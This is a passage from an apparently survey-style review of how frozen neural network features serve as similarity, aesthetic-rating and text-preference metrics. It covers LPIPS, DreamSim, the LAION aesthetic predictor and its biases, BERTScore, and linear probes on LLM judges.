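Severo and colleagues went further and built a metric with neither pretraining nor human labels, called LASI. It processes an image pixel by pixel and predicts each value as a weighted sum of 12 neighbouring values that came earlier in the scan. For each pixel it chooses the 12 weights that would have worked best on the pixels so far, with nearby ones counting more:

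w_i = the w that minimizes Σ_{j<i} 0.8^ℓ(i,j) (n_j·w − x_j)²,

where x_j is a pixel's value, n_j holds its 12 neighbours and ℓ(i,j) is the distance between pixels i and j. The vector w_i is the pixel's embedding. It describes the local texture, because smooth areas, edges and noise each need different weights for a good prediction. The distance between two images is the average distance between their embeddings at the same pixel.

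LASI averages 68.4% on the six BAPPS test sets, above unweighted VGG and half a point below unweighted AlexNet. It gets about nine-tenths of AlexNet's advantage over SSIM by solving small least-squares problems on the two images themselves. On the test sets made with real algorithms, it averages 63.8%, also between the two networks. Pretrained features are therefore sufficient for small patches with low-level damage, but mostly unnecessary.

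Better classifiers make better similarity metrics only up to a point, which suggests that pretraining for classification isn't what matters. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and scored their unweighted features on BAPPS. Scores rose with classification accuracy up to somewhere between 20% and 40%, then fell. ResNet-18, with 52.0% accuracy, scored 68.5, while EfficientNet-B5, with 66.3%, scored 67.2. A ResNet cut down to six layers reached 69.1. The best score, 70.2, came from shallow networks whose training stopped within a few epochs (passes through the data). This matched the best network that Zhang and colleagues had trained on human judgments.

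The cause is still unclear. One possible explanation is that good classifiers learn to ignore blur and noise, which don't change what a picture shows, but Kumar and colleagues found no correlation between a network's sensitivity to distortions and its score as a metric. *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks* (Pihlgren, Nikolaidou and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 ImageNet classifiers, mostly as training targets for other image models, and likewise found that higher classification accuracy didn't predict better results. The choice of layer mattered at least as much as the choice of network.

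### DreamSim: similarity between whole images

BAPPS patches are too small to show much beyond texture and colour. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) collected judgments about whole images that differ in pose, viewpoint, layout or the number of objects. For each triplet, an image generator produced three pictures of the same category, such as one kind of dog. One picture was the reference, and people chose which of the other two was more like it. The team started with 100,000 triplets and dropped a triplet as soon as one valid vote went against the others. The remaining 20,019 triplets, each with at least six unanimous votes and about seven on average, form the NIGHTS dataset.

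This filter removes most contested triplets. A triplet on which 70% of people would agree has only an 8% chance of getting seven matching votes (0.7⁷), while one with 95% agreement has a 70% chance. The noise ceiling on NIGHTS is therefore close to 100%, so a score of 90% on it isn't comparable with a score of 69% on BAPPS.

SSIM scored 57.3% on NIGHTS, not far above chance, and the AlexNet version of LPIPS with linear weights scored 70.7%. Larger and more recent frozen backbones did much better using only the cosine distance between their final embeddings. DINO, which was trained on unlabeled photographs, did best. CLIP and OpenCLIP were trained to match images with captions, and MAE was trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Fu and colleagues also trained a head with one hidden layer of 512 units on the frozen embeddings and, separately, adapted the backbones with rank-16 LoRA.

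| Backbone | Frozen, no head | Frozen, small multilayer head | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 82.1% | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| CLIP | 83.1% | 87.3% | 93.9% |
| OpenCLIP | 87.6% | 89.9% | 95.5% |
| DINO | 90.1% | 91.2% | 94.6% |
| DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP combined | 90.8% | 93.4% | 96.2% |

The combined LoRA model is the metric called DreamSim, so DreamSim is fine-tuned rather than frozen. The head alone gave between 24% (DINO) and 65% (MAE) of the improvement that LoRA gave. The difference is much larger than the variation between training runs. Over five runs, the combined model averaged 93.3% with a head and 95.9% with LoRA, with standard deviations of about 0.3 and 0.4. The head may do worse because it reads only the final embedding, where the backbone may already have lost details of colour and shape. LPIPS reads several layers, but Fu and colleagues didn't try such a head on these backbones.

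Larger backbones were no better here either. The large version of CLIP scored 81.8% without a head, against 83.1% for a smaller one, and OpenCLIP showed the same pattern. Matching the judgments in NIGHTS seems to require some pretraining, since SSIM, which has none, scores close to chance, but more pretraining doesn't improve agreement in any simple way.

Unlike in the LPIPS study, fine-tuning improved agreement on some images unlike those used in training. On TID2013, a database of 3,000 distorted photographs with human quality scores, the combined model's Spearman correlation rose from 0.757 when frozen to 0.814 after LoRA, although the training triplets contained no such distortions. Agreement also rose on BAPPS for nearly every backbone, but it fell on THINGS, a dataset of judgments about different kinds of objects. Fu and colleagues infer that people's quick judgments depend more on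 appearance than on category. A simpler explanation is that all three images in a NIGHTS triplet belong to one category, so the labels contain almost no information about how much a difference in category should count and did not prevent training from reducing its weight. This is the coverage problem from the theory of linear scores, and it can also affect a frozen backbone with a trained head.

### Which object is the odd one out?

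In the THINGS task, a person sees photographs of three different objects and picks the one least like the other two. Random guessing has an accuracy of 33.3%. The dataset's collectors gathered 25 answers for each of 1,000 triplets and used them to estimate a noise ceiling of 67.2%.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, compared a large collection of frozen networks on the odd-one-out task. They first chose the image outside the pair with the highest cosine similarity as the odd one out. Then they learned a square matrix W that multiplies each image's representation x, so that the similarity of images i and j becomes (Wx_i)·(Wx_j). The predicted probability that people see a pair as the most similar is the exponential of that pair's similarity divided by the sum of the exponentials of all three pairs' similarities. This extends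 the Bradley-Terry model from two options to three. They tested the matrix on objects absent from its training data.

Such a matrix is linear but not small. For representations of 768 numbers, it has about 590,000 weights because it can mix any entry with any other. LPIPS and the method of Peterson and colleagues, by contrast, only rescale each entry.

With the matrix, the best backbones reached 60% to 61.5% agreement, which is 79% to 83% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. All of them were trained on very large collections, either of images with captions or of three billion labelled photographs. Within this group, the size of the collection made little difference, and models trained on 400 million images scored in the same narrow range as models trained on 6.6 billion. Across all networks, ImageNet accuracy correlated only weakly with agreement (0.10 before the matrix and 0.22 after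 it). Agreement depended on the training objective and the kind of data, but not on the number of weights or the architecture.

The matrix also improved agreement with two datasets in which people had arranged other photographs on a screen by similarity. Its training had not included those people's answers, which suggests that it picked up something general. The networks did well on triplets that depend on food or animals, but worse on those that depend on sports equipment or objects associated with royalty. A model that learns a separate description of each object directly from the human choices can't score new images, but it reaches about 64% accuracy, so some of the remaining errors are avoidable in principle.

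The choice of triplets limits what these matrices learn. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) extended the work to 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people. It notes that three objects drawn at random usually differ in broad category, so people's choices mainly reveal categories such as animal or vehicle. A transformation trained only to maximize agreement exaggerates those differences at the expense of finer ones, the reverse of what happened with NIGHTS. A second training term counters this by keeping each image's near neighbours where the original network had them. According to *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), the version with this constraint agreed better with people and improved on ordinary vision tasks. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) then fitted a transformation to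 people's uncertainty as well as their choices, so that triplets that divide people should also be close calls for the model.

### Frozen features in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently used newer backbones and tried to rely on fewer human labels. *JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) replaces the learned weights of LPIPS with weights computed from the backbone alone. The backbone is a small frozen version of DINOv2, a successor to DINO. It divides an image into patches and, after the first of its 12 blocks, represents each patch by 384 numbers. These early vectors preserve local detail, but changing them along many directions has little effect on the network's final output.

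Saini and colleagues measure that effect with the matrix J of derivatives of the final output with respect to a patch's early vector. If the vector changes by a small δ, the output changes by about Jδ. They average JᵀJ over patches and images to get a matrix M = E[JᵀJ], so δᵀMδ is the expected squared change in the output. They keep the 64 directions in which M is largest and discard the other 320. The distance between two images is the root mean square difference between their patch vectors along those 64 directions, plus a smaller term for the difference between their final outputs. Computing M takes 100 unlabelled photographs and 35 seconds on one GPU.

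In one TID2013 photograph, for example, compression and colour noise change the pixels by nearly the same amount, but people gave the compressed version a quality score of 1.66 and the noisy one 4.47. The 64 directions hold 14.3% of the squared change in the patch vectors under compression and 6.4% under noise. The resulting distances are 0.516 for compression and 0.129 for noise, so the version people scored lower is also the one with the larger distance.

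Over the whole database, the early features have a Spearman correlation of 0.784 with human scores when all 384 directions count equally, and 0.850 when only the 64 count. The network's final patch vectors score lower, at 0.742. For comparison, Saini and colleagues measured 0.757 for the VGG version of LPIPS and 0.815 for DISTS, another metric fitted to human judgments. When they doubled the image resolution, LPIPS fell to 0.661 and DISTS to 0.717, while their own measure changed little, to 0.845.

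They blame the drop on fitting to human labels, which ties a metric to the images and resolution of its training data. This is plausible but not established, because LPIPS and DISTS also use a different backbone. Saini and colleagues also note that DINOv2's unweighted features, which nobody fitted to human labels, weren't stable when the resolution changed either. Such correlations are also hard to compare between papers, since Fu and colleagues report 0.838 for LPIPS on TID2013, well above the 0.757 here.

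Methods described as using "no human labels" can still use human judgments to choose among options. Saini and colleagues used human scores from two other databases to choose among 245 configurations of their method. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) compares people's judgments with distances in frozen backbones such as CLIP and DINOv2. It fits no head, but picks the layer to report by its correlation with those same judgments. Kumar and colleagues likewise chose their best network by scoring many on BAPPS. Choosing among a few hundred options uses far less human information than training 1,472 weights, but a score on the data that guided the choice will be somewhat too high. Saini and colleagues largely avoid this problem on TID2013 because they used other databases to make their choices.

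The best layer depends on the judgment, though earlier layers tend to be better for distortion and later ones for meaning. On the distortions in TID2013, Saini and colleagues got their best result after the first block, and from the third block onward the correlation never exceeded 0.780. Muttenthaler and colleagues found the final layers best for choosing the odd object out, and Peterson and colleagues found that agreement on animals rose with depth. Kumar and colleagues' ResNets are an exception, since their later layers did better than earlier ones on the distorted patches in BAPPS.

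Frozen features can also transfer, within limits, to images quite unlike photographs. *Seeing Eye to AI?* (Long, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2025) applied the LPIPS formula to charts, using unchanged ImageNet classifiers and no learned weights. Some of these networks matched people's groupings of scatterplots better than a version of SSIM whose settings had been optimized on the same scatterplots. The approach also worked well for judging the sizes of chart symbols, but poorly for their colours and shapes. Long and colleagues suspect that the features capture how marks are arranged in space, while people's judgments of colour and shape also depend on things like cultural association.

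A metric that compares embeddings by cosine similarity may still use a backbone whose weights have been trained for the task. *Evaluating and Preserving High-level Fidelity in Super-Resolution* (2025) scores whether an enlarged image still shows the same content as the original by comparing their embeddings, using CLIP, DINOv2 and two other backbones. The scores beat existing metrics by up to 3 points in Spearman and 10 in Pearson correlation, but only after training had changed all the backbones' weights, so these gains can't be credited to the original representations.

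All of these metrics return one number for a pair of images, although people can compare the same pair in many ways. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected about a million votes on 24,342 triplets of generated images. Each vote picked the odd one out in a particular respect, such as colour, pose or background, and people judged each triplet in more than ten respects on average. A metric with a single distance always picks the same image, even when people choose differently depending on the respect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model that takes the respect as a text prompt. It agreed with people considerably better than existing models did, including on the outputs of 17 image algorithms that were absent from its training data. They trained every version end to end, so it remains an open question whether a frozen backbone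 with a separate light head for each respect could do the same.

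## Agreement studies: ratings of beauty and feeling

The distance between two images can be computed from frozen features without a trained head, but scoring a single image for beauty requires deciding how much each feature counts for or against it. Those weights usually come from fitting a head to people's ratings. These studies therefore measure how well a weighted sum of frozen features can predict average ratings, and some also measure how well it can predict one person's ratings.

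### Mean ratings of 900 photographs

Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, tested 180 networks, mainly on OASIS, a set of 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. At least 100 people rated each photograph for beauty, valence (how negative or positive it made them feel) and arousal (how calm or excited it made them feel). The researchers kept every network frozen and used random projection to compress the activations of large layers to 5,830 numbers. They then predicted each photograph's mean ratings with a ridge regression fitted to the other 899 photographs. This regression can have more weights than there are photographs, so it depends heavily on its quadratic penalty.

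They report results as a share of the explainable variance, r²/R². Here r is the correlation between predicted and actual mean ratings. R is the noise ceiling, estimated by correlating the mean ratings of two halves of the raters and adjusted upwards because each half has fewer people than the full group. For beauty, R is 0.989 and the average r is 0.746, so the share is 0.746²/0.989² ≈ 57%.

The table gives averages over 72 networks trained to recognize objects in ImageNet photographs. Its last row comes from a second set of just over 500 pictures of artworks, buildings, faces and landscapes.

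| Rating | One person with the others' mean | Network with the mean | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.481 | 0.688 | 51% |
| Valence | 0.643 | 0.663 | 45% |
| Beauty | 0.752 | 0.746 | 57% |
| Beauty, second set | 0.461 | 0.671 | 61% |

In the second set, the average network matched the group's mean more closely than any single respondent did. This doesn't make it a better judge of beauty than a person, because the regression learns from averages, which leave out the personal quirks and careless answers in one person's ratings. The table also shows that people agree more about valence than about arousal, but the networks predict valence slightly less well, which suggests that disagreement between raters isn't what limits the prediction of valence.

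Pretraining matters much more here than it did for distorted image patches, where Severo and colleagues' metric, which uses no pretraining, came close to matching frozen classifiers. Each of the 72 networks predicted every rating better with trained weights than with random ones. Accuracy also rose with depth, and the best layer was usually close to the last. Networks trained on the same photographs without category labels did as well as those trained with them (0.688 against 0.685).

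Averaged over the four rows of the table, the best network trained without captions explained 73% of the explainable variance, and the best version of CLIP explained 87%. An earlier preprint by Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024), *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, covered only beauty. Networks trained only on images reached up to 74.6%, and OpenAI's CLIP models reached between 80.5% and 87%. The figures in both studies are probably a little too high because each network's best layer was chosen using the ratings it had to predict.

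CLIP's advantage has at least two possible sources: its 400 million training images and their captions, some of which presumably contain phrases like "a beautiful sunset". To separate the two, Conwell and colleagues compared networks trained on the same 15 million images. Adding captions to image-only training raised the explained share for beauty by 6.7 points, while replacing image-only training with captions made no clear difference. Captions therefore help, but they don't account for all of CLIP's lead, and they may help partly because some of them identify pictures that people call beautiful.

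### Is one affine map enough?

The preprint argues from these numbers that if a linear head predicts beauty ratings accurately, the brain needs nothing more sophisticated than a single affine transformation of perceptual features to produce them. An affine transformation with one output is a linear probe. The PNAS paper more cautiously proposes that perceptual learning may be more central to feeling than many psychological theories assume.

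This is mostly right as a claim about what suffices to predict the average rating of these photographs, although networks that did not learn from captions still leave about a quarter of the explainable variance in beauty unexplained. Accurate prediction is not enough to support it as a claim about how people judge beauty, because very different representations can predict the same ratings. For example, Conwell and colleagues had a model write a caption for each photograph, then fitted the same kind of regression to a language model's representation of the caption alone. This explained 38.6% of the explainable variance, and a better captioner with a better text model explained 59.9%. These results don't imply that people find a photograph beautiful by composing a sentence about it. Pixels, object categories and words all carry information about whether a photograph shows a sunset, an injury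 or litter, and a regression can use any of them to predict the rating.

A single map for beauty should also work on new kinds of pictures. Conwell and colleagues tested this by fitting the head to one group of pictures and applying it to another. Heads transferred fairly well between the landscapes of the two sets, with correlations of 0.45 in one direction and 0.47 in the other. Within the second set, faces were the easiest category to predict, at 0.88, but the predictions of a head fitted to those faces had an average correlation of only 0.06 with the beauty ratings of OASIS pictures. A single map could still exist, because a head trained on a small number of faces can't learn the weights of features that hardly vary between faces. But the high accuracies are specific to particular collections of pictures, and a general map, if there is one, would have to be trained on much broader data.

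OASIS is favourable in this respect because its makers picked photographs to evoke positive and negative feelings. The ratings therefore cover a wide range, and people largely agree about the extremes.

### Shared and personal taste

A mean rating describes only the taste that people share, and how much they share depends on the pictures. In the second set, one person's beauty ratings correlated with the others' mean at 0.575 for landscapes and 0.275 for art. Squaring these correlations roughly estimates the shared variance in one person's ratings, about 33% for landscapes and 8% for art. The rest is a mixture of stable personal taste and inconsistency, and separating the two would require repeated ratings by the same people.

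Conwell and colleagues also fitted heads to the ratings of individual respondents, each of whom had rated about 225 OASIS photographs. The average correlation between a head's predictions and the person's own ratings was 0.43 for beauty, 0.40 for valence and 0.38 for arousal. For beauty, it ranged from −0.08 for the least predictable person to 0.67 for the most predictable, and people with typical taste were easier to predict.

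These personal heads probably did worse than a head trained to predict the average person's ratings would have. The average network's predictions correlate 0.746 with the mean ratings, and one person's ratings correlate 0.752 with them. If the network's errors are unrelated to that person's departures from the group, a head trained on the means should correlate about 0.56 (0.746 × 0.752) with the person's ratings. The personal head is trained on the person's own ratings, which are the right target, but learning from 225 noisy labels lowers its accuracy more than the better target raises it.

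A sensible remedy is to start from the crowd and move towards the individual as ratings come in. Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026), in *Undertone*, do this with frozen networks only. They ask six vision-language models to rate each picture from 1 to 10, and combine the models' average ratings and internal activations with features from three image encoders into a vector of 391 entries. They fit one ridge regression to each of several hundred other raters, which gives them a mean weight vector μ and a matrix V that describes how people's weights vary around it. For a new person who has given ratings y to images with feature vectors X, the estimated weights are

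ŵ = (V⁻¹ + XᵀX/σ²)⁻¹ (V⁻¹μ + Xᵀy/σ²),

where σ² is the noise in a single rating. With no ratings, ŵ = μ and the prediction is the crowd's. Each new rating pulls ŵ towards the person's own taste, mostly along directions in which other people are known to differ, so ten ratings have to choose among known kinds of taste and don't have to determine 391 weights from nothing.

Jadhav and colleagues tested the method on 200 people who had rated photographs and 200 who had rated artworks. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the method's predictions and each person's ratings of pictures held back for testing.

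| What the head learned from | Photographs | Artworks |
|---|---|---|
| Other people only | 0.640 | 0.421 |
| 10 of the person's own ratings only | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Other people and 10 own ratings | 0.648 | 0.532 |
| 100 of the person's own ratings only | 0.606 | 0.554 |
| Other people and 100 own ratings | 0.676 | 0.627 |

For photographs, even 100 of a person's own ratings predict their taste less well than a model based on everyone else's ratings. Adding the personal ratings to that model gains only 0.036 for photographs, compared with 0.206 for artworks. This fits with people agreeing more about landscapes than about art, although the two studies used different pictures and raters.

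The frozen features hold much information about personal taste, but a head needs many labels to learn it without other people's ratings. Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, had the same difficulty with a separate linear probe for each person. Jadhav and colleagues note that, on the same photographs, those probes reached about 0.4 with ten ratings, while asking the model for a rating gave 0.57. Networks fine-tuned on the same photo collection are more accurate than the new method under the collection's original test procedure (0.723 against 0.678 with 100 ratings).

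### Other image sets

In *Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality*, Bartho, Thoemmes and Redies (2023) examine how far a result on one image collection applies to others. They drew 500 images from each of twelve sets of photographs, paintings and AI-generated pictures. Two sets had two kinds of rating each, which made fourteen prediction tasks. For each task, they reduced every convolutional layer of a frozen VGG19 classifier to 20 numbers per image and fitted a linear regression, training on half of the images and testing on the other half. For comparison, they used 20 image properties computed by fixed formulas, such as saturation, contrast, symmetry and image size.

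The best layer on average, the thirteenth of sixteen, explained 11% of the variance in the ratings, with a range of 2% to 23% across the fourteen tasks. The fixed formulas explained 12%, and the layer and the formulas together explained 17%. Sets with the same source or the same survey question didn't have similar results.

Noise in the ratings can't fully explain this spread. AVA, a collection of about 250,000 photographs from an online contest site, has around 210 ratings per image, but the same layer explained only 3% of the variance there, compared with 10% to 14% on three sets with five ratings per image. A likelier cause is that contest voters judge how well a photograph fits a theme, such as "chocolate" or "death", which isn't visible in the image. Researchers later collected ordinary quality ratings for a subset of AVA in an online survey, and these correlate only 0.49 with the contest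 scores. Two sets of ratings of the same photographs can therefore measure quite different things, and a head trained on one set learns to predict what that set measures.

The low percentages are weak evidence about frozen features in general. On OASIS, Bartho and colleagues explained at most 17% of the variance in beauty ratings from a network layer alone, while the average network in the PNAS study explained more than half. Bartho and colleagues used an older network, 250 training images and 20 numbers per image. They kept the method simple so that the sets would be comparable.

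AVA ratings also look much more predictable with a better backbone and more labels. In *CLIP knows image aesthetics*, Hentschel, Kobs and Hotho (2022) trained on about 230,000 of AVA's photographs and tested on the remaining 25,551. They compared vision transformers of similar design, one of which was trained to name the objects in ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Spearman correlation with mean rating |
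|---|---|
| CLIP, frozen, text prompts only | 0.539 |
| ImageNet network, frozen, linear probe | 0.574 |
| ImageNet network, fine-tuned | 0.660 |
| CLIP, frozen, linear probe | 0.683 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 0.731 |

The prompt method trains no weights. It compares the image's embedding with those of phrases containing words like "outstanding" and "horrible", though the researchers used AVA's training ratings to choose the wording. The linear probe has 768 weights and beats the fully fine-tuned ImageNet network, so on this task the choice of backbone mattered more than whether it was frozen or fine-tuned. Hentschel and colleagues think this is because a network trained to name objects learns to ignore lighting and composition, while captions often mention them.

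Fine-tuning CLIP added 0.048 in their experiment, but this gain varies between studies. *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025) used a different split of AVA and reported 0.710 for a linear direction in the same CLIP model's frozen embeddings, 0.730 for a nonlinear head and 0.700 after fine-tuning. CLIP also performed best among the frozen backbones compared in *XPASS-Vis* (2026), with an average correlation of 0.706 across several kinds of image. Every backbone did worst on fashion images.

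### The LAION predictor

The most influential scorer of this kind began as a hobbyist's experiment. In December 2021, RiversHaveWings (2021) described on social media how to fit a linear regression from CLIP embeddings to AVA's mean ratings. OpenAI used the same procedure to evaluate its image generator in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022). LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, then built a predictor to select attractive pictures from its collection of 5.86 billion web images. LAION's founder, Schuhmann (2022), explains in *LAION-Aesthetics* that the first version was trained on only 5,000 rated images, and that its results were encouraging enough to justify gathering many more ratings for a second.

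People often call the second version a multilayer network, and its code looks like one. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* shows five layers on top of a frozen CLIP model, with 1,024, 128, 64, 16 and finally 1 output. Together they have 927,969 trained numbers. But the nonlinear functions between the layers are switched off, so in use the head only multiplies by one matrix after another:

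s = W₅W₄W₃W₂W₁h + b = w·h + b.

The five matrices multiply into a single row of 768 weights, so the head, including its bias, is equivalent to a linear probe with 769 parameters. Schuhmann had also trained nonlinear heads with slightly lower error, but he preferred the linear one because its ranking of LAION's images looked better to him.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where the ratings came from.

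| Training set | Images | Mean ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 210.1 | Members of an English-language photo-contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts, rating generated images |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.48 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

A single rating per image is less of a problem than it looks, because a linear head pools evidence over many images and random errors tend to cancel, though a taste that the raters share does not. In the second set, 50 people supplied 87% of all ratings, and according to the documentation they lean towards science, fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. Training also treated AVA's contest scores as equivalent to the other ratings, which measure how much someone likes a picture on a scale from 1 to 10.

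The head agrees moderately with other people's ratings. Jadhav and colleagues measured a Spearman correlation of 0.620 between its scores and mean ratings on a set of 3,000 photographs, and 0.402 on another set of 1,000. They also averaged the ratings of six frozen vision-language models which, as far as anyone knows, had not been trained on either set's ratings. These averages matched people's ratings much more closely, with correlations of 0.835 and 0.608.

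Developers nevertheless used its scores to choose training images for some image generators. LAION published the 1.2 billion English-captioned images that scored at least 4.5, and smaller sets with higher cut-offs. Stable Diffusion's developers trained its first version on the images scoring 5 or more. Others have since trained generators directly to raise the score. Researchers often treat a score of 6.5 as the threshold for a high-quality image, which only 625,000 images in the collection reach.

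Taylor and colleagues found that, among LAION's images, those with captions mentioning women are over-represented above the 6.5 mark, while those with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people are under-represented. They then scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, of which 177 reached 6.5. Nearly all of these were paintings, prints or photographs by western or Japanese artists, and none came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. On WikiArt, a collection of mostly western paintings, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, reached 6.5, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso.

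The evidence for a taste for realistic pictures is stronger than the evidence for a taste for western ones. European sculpture and decorative arts have a median score of 4.72, with only one of 37,709 images reaching 6.5, and the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania have a median of 4.71. Photographs of objects score low wherever the objects come from, which keeps departments that consist mostly of objects below the cut-off. The WikiArt results avoid this problem because they compare paintings with paintings, and their median falls from 5.87 for realism to 4.96 for abstract expressionism. A taste for realism is unsurprising because the training data are mostly photographs. But an audit of one scorer can't separate the raters' taste from what CLIP's embeddings make easy to predict. Separating them would require a second head on the same embeddings, trained on other people's ratings.

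Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened or darkened the skin in portraits in small steps, left the rest of each picture unchanged, and recorded how the LAION score changed. On 54 AI-generated pictures, darker skin raised the score and lighter skin lowered it, which on its own would suggest a strong preference for dark skin. On 210 real photographs, both changes lowered the score. Darkening lowered it more than lightening did, but the difference was less than a sixth as large as on the AI-generated pictures. Making the same changes to everything except the skin lowered the score about as much. The score therefore responded mainly to how much a photograph had been altered. Apparent ethnicity also involves features such as hair and face shape, so the experiment leaves open whether the predictor scores some groups of people higher than others.

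## Agreement studies: preferences between texts

Researchers first scored texts much as LPIPS scores images, by measuring how close a machine's text is to a human-written reference in a frozen network's representation. Many requests have no single good answer to use as a reference, so newer scorers predict which of two answers people would prefer. Their accuracy depends heavily on the comparisons used to test them, and the largest gains from reading frozen activations occur on benchmarks where an answer's length predicts the label.

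### Comparing a text with a reference

The best-known scorer of the older kind is BERTScore. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, gives each token (a word or part of one) a vector that also depends on the surrounding text. BERTScore pairs every token of the reference with the most similar token of the machine's text and averages the similarities:

R = Σ_i g_i max_j cos(x_i, y_j) / Σ_i g_i.

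x_i and y_j are the vectors of tokens in the reference and in the machine's text, and g_i is a weight that is larger for rarer words. Matching in the opposite direction gives a second average, P, and the usual score combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) describes such metrics as a response to older ones that don't account for meaning. A metric that counts shared words gives "the movie was boring" a low score against "the film was dull", although the vectors for "movie" and "film" are similar. BERT stays frozen and BERTScore has no trained head. Other neural text metrics use fine-tuning. For example, BARTScore, the main comparison in *DiffScore* (2026), measures how probable a text is under a fine-tuned language model.

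BERTScore can still order texts fairly well, but its numbers are hard to interpret. On pairs of legal sentences, *JUDGEBERT* (2025) found that most metrics had a low to moderate correlation with human ratings of how well the meaning was preserved. BERTScore came second, behind a model trained for the task, but 82% of its scores were higher than the human ratings. *What Comes Next?* (2026) compared BERTScore with a language-model judge instead of people, across 32 configurations of story-continuing systems, and the two orderings agreed fairly well (Spearman 0.70). But on a ten-point scale, BERTScore put every configuration between 8.0 and 9.1, while the judge's scores ranged from 3.3 to 9.4. Fitting a slope and an offset to human ratings would spread out BERTScore's numbers but couldn't correct their order.

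Prompted language models are now the main alternative. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites a review in which these models agreed with people better than older metrics did, though the correlations were still low to moderate and varied a lot between methods. Recent work often uses embedding metrics as baselines. For example, *Beyond Text Matching* (2026) compares embedding metrics and language-model judges against experts' ratings of text about compiled software.

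### Prompted verdicts and probes

In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a linear probe on a frozen LLM judge predicts people's choices better than the judge's own verdict does. The models had between 0.5 billion and 123 billion weights. Developers had already fine-tuned all of them to follow instructions, usually with some human preference data, and the weights were frozen only after that.

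The method runs the model twice on each comparison. One prompt ends with a statement that the better text is Choice 1, and the other ends with the same statement about Choice 2. The researchers take the activations at the final token of each prompt, h₁ and h₂. From each they subtract its average over the dataset, which removes the difference that comes merely from reading a "1" instead of a "2". The probe then predicts

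P(Choice 1 is better) = σ(w·(h₁ − h₂)).

The two prompts differ only in the stated choice, so subtracting their activations cancels most of the information about the texts' subject and wording. If the model's assessment of that choice is the largest remaining difference, it can be found without labels. Maiya and colleagues therefore also built an unsupervised probe from the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so someone still has to decide which end means "better".

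On MT-Bench, both probes matched the majority vote of a human panel with an F1 score (a number between 0 and 1 that combines two kinds of error) of about 0.8, higher than prompting. Maiya and colleagues then used six more datasets, three with human ratings of summaries or stories and three that test common sense. The unsupervised probes beat prompting for every model except the smallest, and a small model with a probe usually beat a much larger prompted model from the same family. Probes trained on 5,000 labelled examples did better still. In the Gemma 2 models, these supervised probes also beat LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same examples. The researchers fine-tuned for only one epoch, and they expect fine-tuning to overtake probes given enough labels.

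Labels improved the probes' scores on the dataset they were trained on but lowered their scores on other datasets. When the researchers trained probes for Llama 3.1 70B on one of the six datasets and tested them on the other five, the supervised probes averaged 0.73 and the unsupervised ones 0.83. For example, a probe trained on ratings of news summaries scored 0.78 with labels and 0.99 without them at choosing the more sensible ending for a short story. With labels, the probe apparently learned to use features that predict ratings of summaries in particular.

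The probes decode preference, but there is no sign that the models use the probes' directions to judge. Maiya and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the final token's activations at every layer, and the F1 score of the model's own verdicts on MT-Bench changed by no more than 0.03. This may be because the probes read activations after the prompt has stated a choice. The directions may reflect how the model processes a stated answer, and the model may compare the texts differently when it has to produce the answer itself.

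### Fifty judges on eight benchmarks

Mukherjee and Sitaram compared verdicts and probes on a larger scale, with 50 open-weight judges and eight benchmarks of human-labelled pairs. They kept the judges frozen, trained separate probes for each judge and benchmark, and tested the probes by cross-validation. The per-layer probe, described earlier, reads a single provisional verdict from each layer. The activation probe reads 48 summary features of the activations. The table shows average agreement with the human labels. Its "length only" column gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on the benchmark's labels using only the lengths of the answers.

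| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Per-layer probe | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy part | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
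| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 55.5% |
| Mean | 66% | 57.7% | 62.5% | 69.4% | 72.1% |

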